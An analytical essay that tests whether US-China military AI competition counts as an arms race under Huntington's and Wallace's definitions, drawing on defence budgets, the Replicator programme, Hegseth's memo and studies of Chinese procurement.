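### Telling a race from modernisation

Critics can reply that if no minimum speed is required, this argument makes every modernisation programme an arms race, because armed forces are always replacing old equipment. Scharre uses Wallace's test to avoid this result. Huntington sets no threshold but admits that an arms race is "necessarily a matter of degree".

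Huntington requires that the buildup be competitive, so that both powers "consciously determine" their arms by reference to each other's. A navy that replaces worn-out ships on a fixed schedule is not in an arms race, and neither is an army that buys better software because it has come on the market. The increase must also be progressive, so a single round of new equipment is not enough.

Some American reasoning about military AI clearly has this form. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that turned out to decide faster, even if badly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes the question as an example of a security dilemma, but it also shows the kind of reasoning that Huntington's definition requires. However, Work was describing a possible future, not a decision anyone had made.

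Hegseth's memo is harder to classify. He sets relative goals, which are to build on a lead over "adversaries", update systems faster than the enemy can adapt, and stay ahead of opponents who have AI of their own. His orders are also mostly about speed, which fits Huntington's view that the main question in a qualitative race is "How soon?" The armed forces must be able to use the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive testing and other requirements that are not set by law. He accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems may not do what their users intend.

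But Hegseth names no rival state, and he says American commercial innovation drives the race. The 30-day deadline depends on when companies release their models, not on what China does. A department that adopts each new model because it is available looks more like the American navy of the 1880s, which Huntington excluded from his definition, than like the British navy of 1909. The memo's classified annexes may be more specific about rivals, but the public text is better evidence of hurry than of a response to a particular rival.

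A race also needs a second participant. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A state could ignore that contest and still compete hard in military AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves open whether the competition is a real arms race or ordinary modernisation.

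### The missing finish line

In their Lawfare essay, law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the metaphor of a race. The AI Action Plan compares AI with the space race, which most people consider to have ended when Americans landed on the Moon. AI has no such finish line. Each side will keep adding capabilities, and could win for good only by conquering the other, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission.

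Arbel and Tokson also say that a lead in AI would not last. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but they think those leads depended on factories and practical know-how that are much harder to copy than ideas about AI.

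All this is a strong objection to the promise of winning, but not to the term "arms race", at least in Huntington's sense, because his qualitative race has no finish line either. He describes such races as "always beginning, never ending". He writes that a lead in quality is always lost once achieved because rivals soon make the same discoveries, which is much the same reason that Arbel and Tokson give. They come close to conceding that arms races have no finish line when they say that those between superpowers have not historically ended with one side holding a lasting advantage.

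Huntington also mentions states that seek an "ultimate" weapon, which would make further military effort unnecessary whatever anyone else did. He warns that such goals can make a government forget that power is relative. Some people expect AI to be that weapon because a system able to improve itself might extend its lead faster than others could follow. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and think the need for chips, factories and electricity will slow the leader. If they are wrong, Huntington's account also fails, because he too assumes that the second state has time to catch up.

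They also worry that talk of a race could cause one, as each country takes the other's investment for a threat and responds with more of its own. This supports the other side's case, because mutual fear can cause an arms race in Huntington's sense. A description that is false now could later become accurate.

### Two sides, and not necessarily a war

Supporters of the "arms race" label would have to give up some of their favourite claims if they accepted Huntington's definition. The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons warned of a "global AI arms race". *Is the World in an AI Arms Race?*, an article in *The National Interest*, describes Washington, Beijing, Brussels and Moscow as following the same strategic impulse, and CNAS adds Canada, France and Singapore to the list of competitors. Huntington calls a general race of this kind a fallacy. Singapore and Canada may both be buying military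 AI, but they are not arming against each other. To use Huntington's definition, supporters have to name two states or two coalitions and show that each is responding to the other.

The peacetime condition excludes more cases. Quaranto's examples include AI-guided drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine and Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. These show what military AI can do, and other countries may arm because of what they have seen. But Russia and Ukraine are at war with each other, so their competition in drones is not an arms race in Huntington's sense.

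The label also does not imply that war is coming. Huntington thought a qualitative race might be "a most desirable form of competition" for the United States and the Soviet Union, because frequent innovation keeps the two sides roughly equal and gives the one behind a new chance to catch up. AI competition shows some sign of the same tendency. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, though these figures do not measure the gap in military strength.

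There are reasons for less optimism. Huntington thought the danger of war was greatest early in a race, and a race in military AI would still be young. Arbel and Tokson fear that a state might attack first if it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive weapon, much as Tirpitz feared a British attack on his unfinished fleet. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that arms races are most closely associated with war when they occur within an existing rivalry, as this one would, but it treats the added risk of a great-power war as uncertain and possibly modest.

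People who agree that there is a race disagree about what to do. Hegseth wants to go faster. Geist wanted AI researchers to watch for dangerous developments in weapons, take more care over security and talk informally with their counterparts abroad, so that governments would have something to build on if they later negotiated limits. Huntington, who favoured limits on numbers but not on innovation, would have asked which kind these were.

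## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Huntington's definition and Wallace's growth test both require two rivals to be building up arms in response to each other. The dispute over AI is therefore about what counts as arms, how fast the United States and China are adding to them, and whether each is reacting to the other.

### Does AI count as armaments?

Huntington did not think every contest for national power was an arms race. He called mercantilist policies, under which rulers competed for bullion, "in some respects the seventeenth century equivalents" of arms races, which suggests he did not consider them arms races themselves.

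Much AI competition looks more like mercantilism than an arms race, because a data centre adds to a country's wealth but is not necessarily part of its armed forces. According to Asia Times, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on course to spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, while Alibaba, the most ambitious Chinese investor, had committed about $53 billion over three years.

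Supporters of the "arms race" label can point to a German complaint that Huntington records. At the first Hague Conference, in 1899, Russia proposed that states stop increasing their military budgets for five years. The Germans replied that Russia already had all the soldiers it needed and could still build strategic railways to its western border, which would threaten Germany more than extra soldiers. The League of Nations had the same difficulty in the 1920s, when states disagreed over whether some things were armaments or peaceful means to prosperity.

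Huntington tells this story to explain why general disarmament fails, so it doesn't show that he would have counted railways as arms. He also says that all of a state's resources contribute in some way to its military strength, but if that were enough to make something an armament, gold would be one too. A government with gold still has to recruit, equip and train an army, while a railway to the frontier gets existing soldiers there sooner. This difference helps with AI, because the less a state has to do before a civilian asset has a military effect, the stronger the case for counting that asset as part of the state's forces.

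By that standard, AI built into weapons counts. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?* ("An/No 'AI Arms Race'?"), argue that AI is at most a component of a weapon. They quote the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thought "math race" would be a better name. But they note that Roff accepts that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, are weapons.

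General-purpose models are harder to classify. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the technology policy expert R. David Edelman said that these models speed up the development of cyberattacks but can also do much better security work on code that would otherwise be released full of vulnerabilities. Such a model might also find a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet.

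An intelligence service would value a new way to break a rival's codes and might need to do little more before using it, which would make the discovery more like a railway than gold. But the country's own systems would probably rely on the same kinds of cryptography, so its government might first use the discovery to repair them. Russia's railways ran towards Germany, which made their purpose fairly plain, whereas a general-purpose model has no set purpose until someone decides what to do with it.

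The most defensible answer is that a tool an armed force or intelligence service makes with a general-purpose model can be an armament, but the model itself is not. This distinction will be harder to maintain as it takes less time to turn a model into such a tool. Hegseth's order that the armed forces be able to use new models within 30 days is meant to shorten that time.

Diehl and Lambach accept that superintelligence could set off a real arms race, for instance by upsetting the nuclear balance, but in 2022 they thought it was a long way off. That now looks much less certain. In the Brookings podcast, Edelman said there was an argument that a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended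 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in 2024. If a government ran such a programme for military advantage, the comparison with mercantilism would no longer fit.

### How large are the increases?

US military AI spending has clearly grown, but nobody has a consistent series of figures for either country. Diehl and Lambach cited $2 billion for a research campaign that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began in 2018, and $1.5 billion over 2021–2026 for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the Pentagon gave autonomous systems their own section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion for them. For fiscal 2027, it asked for about $54 billion for the group that took over Replicator, a programme to buy large numbers of cheap autonomous systems.

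The best public estimate of Chinese military AI procurement comes from an older study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), *Harnessed Lightning*, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They examined about 66,000 public purchasing records from some eight months of 2020, found 343 contracts for AI equipment, and estimated that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, spent more than $1.6 billion a year on it.

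| Figure | Amount | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US autonomy request, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with some software | Much of the AI used in intelligence, planning and logistics |
| US autonomous warfare request, fiscal 2027 | about $54 billion | Money for one group | AI and drones that other parts of the Pentagon buy |
| US national defence request, fiscal 2026 | $1.01 trillion, up 13.4% | Defence spending of all kinds | Private investment in AI |
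| US national defence request, fiscal 2027 | $1.5 trillion, up about 42% | Defence spending of all kinds | Private investment in AI |
| China's official defence budget, 2026 | about 1.9 trillion yuan, up 7% | Spending that the government announces as defence | Some military research and other costs |
| Chinese military AI contracts, 2020 | more than $1.6 billion a year | AI equipment in public purchasing records | Secret contracts and the PLA's own research |

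These figures cannot be combined into a growth rate or a reliable ratio between the two countries' spending. The American figures are requests, and much of the money for 2027 depended on a separate bill that Congress had not passed when the Pentagon made the request. The autonomy figures also include a great deal of spending on hardware, such as drones, that may contain little AI. The Chinese estimate includes only what the PLA bought openly.

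A later study from the same centre, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou 2025), identified 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. That is far more per month than in 2020, and some of the difference probably reflects real growth. But the two studies collected their records differently, so comparing the counts doesn't show how much.

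Wallace's test uses total military spending, for which the data are better. After inflation, the American request for 2026 grew by about 10 percent, roughly his threshold. Nearly all the growth came from a one-off law, while the regular defence budget stayed about flat. If Congress granted the whole 2027 request, real growth would be well over 30 percent. China's official budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025 and 7 percent in 2026, with little inflation. Those rates are above what Scharre counts as normal growth but below the threshold for an arms race.

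China probably spends more than it announces. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military put the real total 40 to 90 percent above the official budget. But hidden spending raises the growth rate only if it is growing faster than the rest, and an estimate for one year can't show whether it is. On the public figures, the United States may now pass the test, but China does not. Both have to pass, so the two countries are not in an arms race by Wallace's definition as Scharre describes it.

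Wallace's original index is less clear-cut, because it multiplies the two states' growth rates. If both states increase military spending by 10 percent, they score 100 before smoothing. If one increases it by 35 percent and the other by 7, they score 245. The American request for 2027 could produce a high score even if China's growth rate did not change. This seems to be a flaw, since the index can make a buildup by one state look like a race between two.

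Even a high score would not show an arms race in AI, because most of the increase in American defence spending is for other things. The $13.4 billion for autonomy was only about 1.3 percent of the 2026 defence request. In 2027, the $54 billion would be under 4 percent of the total and about an eighth of the increase, even if all of it were new money.

The increases are easily large enough to meet Huntington's definition. In the United States, autonomous systems have grown from a small research effort into a major category of procurement, and the PLA is buying AI regularly. The American programme is also no longer purely qualitative, because it includes a plan to buy drones by the thousand. Huntington thought quantitative races were more likely than qualitative ones to end in war.

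### Is each state reacting to the other?

Governments sometimes say openly that they are arming because of a rival. Huntington quotes a German army bill of 1880 that added 25,000 men. Its preamble cited military reforms abroad and warned of "too considerable a numerical superiority of the enemy's forces". Germany justified further increases in the same way, pointing to France in 1887 and to France and Russia in 1893.

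The American evidence for Replicator is almost as direct. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said the programme would help the United States overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass": more ships, missiles and people. To offset that advantage, she planned to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. She did not name a ratio, but autonomous drones and Chinese warships can fight each other, so they are complementary forces in Huntington's sense.

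Other American statements also refer to rivals. Diehl and Lambach quote Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, who in 2021 called China "our pacing challenge" in AI. A national commission on AI wanted the armed forces to "continuously out-innovate potential adversaries", which is a relative but not a numerical goal. According to a congressional report of December 2020, the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons but might need to develop them if potential adversaries did.

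China's government has been less explicit about particular programmes. In its 2019 white paper *China's National Defense in the New Era*, it accused the United States of innovating "in pursuit of absolute military superiority" and warned of a growing technological gap between the PLA and the leading armed forces. This is good evidence that the government was afraid and judged its forces against those of other countries, but the white paper covers all of defence and does not link any purchase of AI to an American one.

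Fedasiuk and colleagues come closer to showing that China is reacting to American forces. They found that the PLA was investing in systems to jam and blind American sensor networks, which PLA leaders considered especially vulnerable. A state that buys jammers to defeat a particular rival's sensors is reacting to that rival's forces, even if it doesn't have similar forces itself.

Diehl and Lambach conclude that the United States and China have a "direct and reactive" relationship in military AI. By their account, the Pentagon began to promote AI around 2014 to preserve its military lead. China did not respond directly at first. Many analysts think its national AI plan of July 2017 was a response to an American policy report of October 2016 and to the victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol. In 2018 the Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and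 published an AI strategy, both partly inspired by Chinese models.

That is close to what Huntington means by competitive, yet Diehl and Lambach deny that there is an AI arms race. They rely on Scharre's argument about spending, which Huntington's definition does not require. They also doubt that states can act as single competitors, because research crosses borders and companies have their own interests. Google, for instance, left the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018 after more than 3,000 employees protested. These doubts are a good reason not to treat all AI research as a contest between governments, but they matter less for what armed forces buy. Diehl and Lambach make an exception for autonomous weapons, where they see more resemblance to a classic arms race, so their evidence fits a narrow use of the label quite well.

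They also report signs of restraint by China, which called for a ban on the battlefield use of lethal autonomous weapons in 2017 and supported binding international rules in 2019. But China continued research that would let it field such weapons quickly, and its definition of them was ambiguous. These statements don't show that it had decided not to compete.

### Other reasons to build AI

The strongest argument against reciprocity is that both countries would build much the same AI even without a rival. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) summarise their study with Lambach of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They compared what each of the three expected to gain, how it organised research, what motivated it and what it took AI to be.

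Schmid and colleagues describe an arms race as unified states seeking security at each other's expense, with the technology as a weapon. The papers fit that description poorly. Governments mixed security with economic growth and prestige, worked through networks of companies and universities, and usually presented AI as a key technology for the whole economy. Their ideas about gains ranged from contests that only one side could win to cooperation that could benefit everyone. Schmid and colleagues therefore prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race". *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, PEASEC's short English account of the study, adds that opportunities for cooperation across borders exist but governments rarely use them. PEASEC is Schmid and Reuter's research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

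This is strong evidence about AI policy as a whole but weaker evidence about military AI, because the papers include plans for universities, industry and research funding, which would naturally emphasise economic goals. The ones Schmid and colleagues cite date from 2017 to 2021, before Replicator and Hegseth's memo. Their contrast also depends on a narrower idea of an arms race than Huntington's, which does not require a state to arm only for security.

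The United States and China may not want the same thing from AI. In the Brookings podcast, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology there, said American laboratories are intensely focused on AGI, while China mainly wants to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government services. He told a House committee much the same in April (Chan, 2026). Edelman said American laboratories are "chasing the prize" and China is "chasing the application". He thinks Americans often use the idea of a race to justify policies after the fact, though he sees it as more deeply built into Chinese politics and economics.

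If Chan and Edelman are right, describing the whole competition as a race to one goal is misleading. But two countries' armed forces can still react to each other even when their companies want different things. China's emphasis on applying AI may even help its military. Chan expects China to innovate faster in robots and autonomous drones because it has the largest supply chain for their parts and the most factories to use them in. These are civilian strengths, but many of the same parts would be useful in weapons.

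Chan and Edelman also describe a reaction that has little to do with weapons. American export controls have limited the number of advanced chips that Chinese laboratories can get, giving China a strong reason to build a complete chip industry. Edelman wonders whether American policy has become a self-fulfilling prophecy by strengthening Chinese nationalists who already wanted self-reliance. The reaction is real, but the two states are competing over industrial capacity, which again resembles mercantilism.

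Wars elsewhere are another reason to buy military AI. When Hegseth ordered the armed forces to speed up drone purchases in July 2025, he cited both the casualties drones were causing in Ukraine and the millions of drones America's adversaries produce. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Newsweek (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That success gives commanders a reason to want more such systems whatever China does. But the Iran war cannot be the original reason for the $1.5 trillion defence request, because President Trump had proposed that figure in January.

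Chatham House (2026) reports that more countries are also developing their own AI because they fear depending on others. *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races* (2025), a collection of articles in the journal *Geopolitics*, replaces the single "AI arms race" with several overlapping competitions in which AI strengthens nuclear, cyber and air forces. This fits Huntington's view that a race usually centres on one kind of force, and makes reciprocity easier to test, because one can ask why each state bought a particular weapon.

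On that narrower question, the evidence is strongest for autonomous weapons and the systems meant to defeat them. At least one large American programme began as a response to China, and some Chinese purchases were aimed at American forces. Huntington recognises that arms policies usually have mixed motives, so commercial and wartime motives don't rule out a race, but they make it hard to say how much of either buildup the rivalry explains. The evidence is thinner on the Chinese side. A Chinese order for autonomous weapons placed explicitly in response to an American programme would be more decisive than another estimate of either country's budget.
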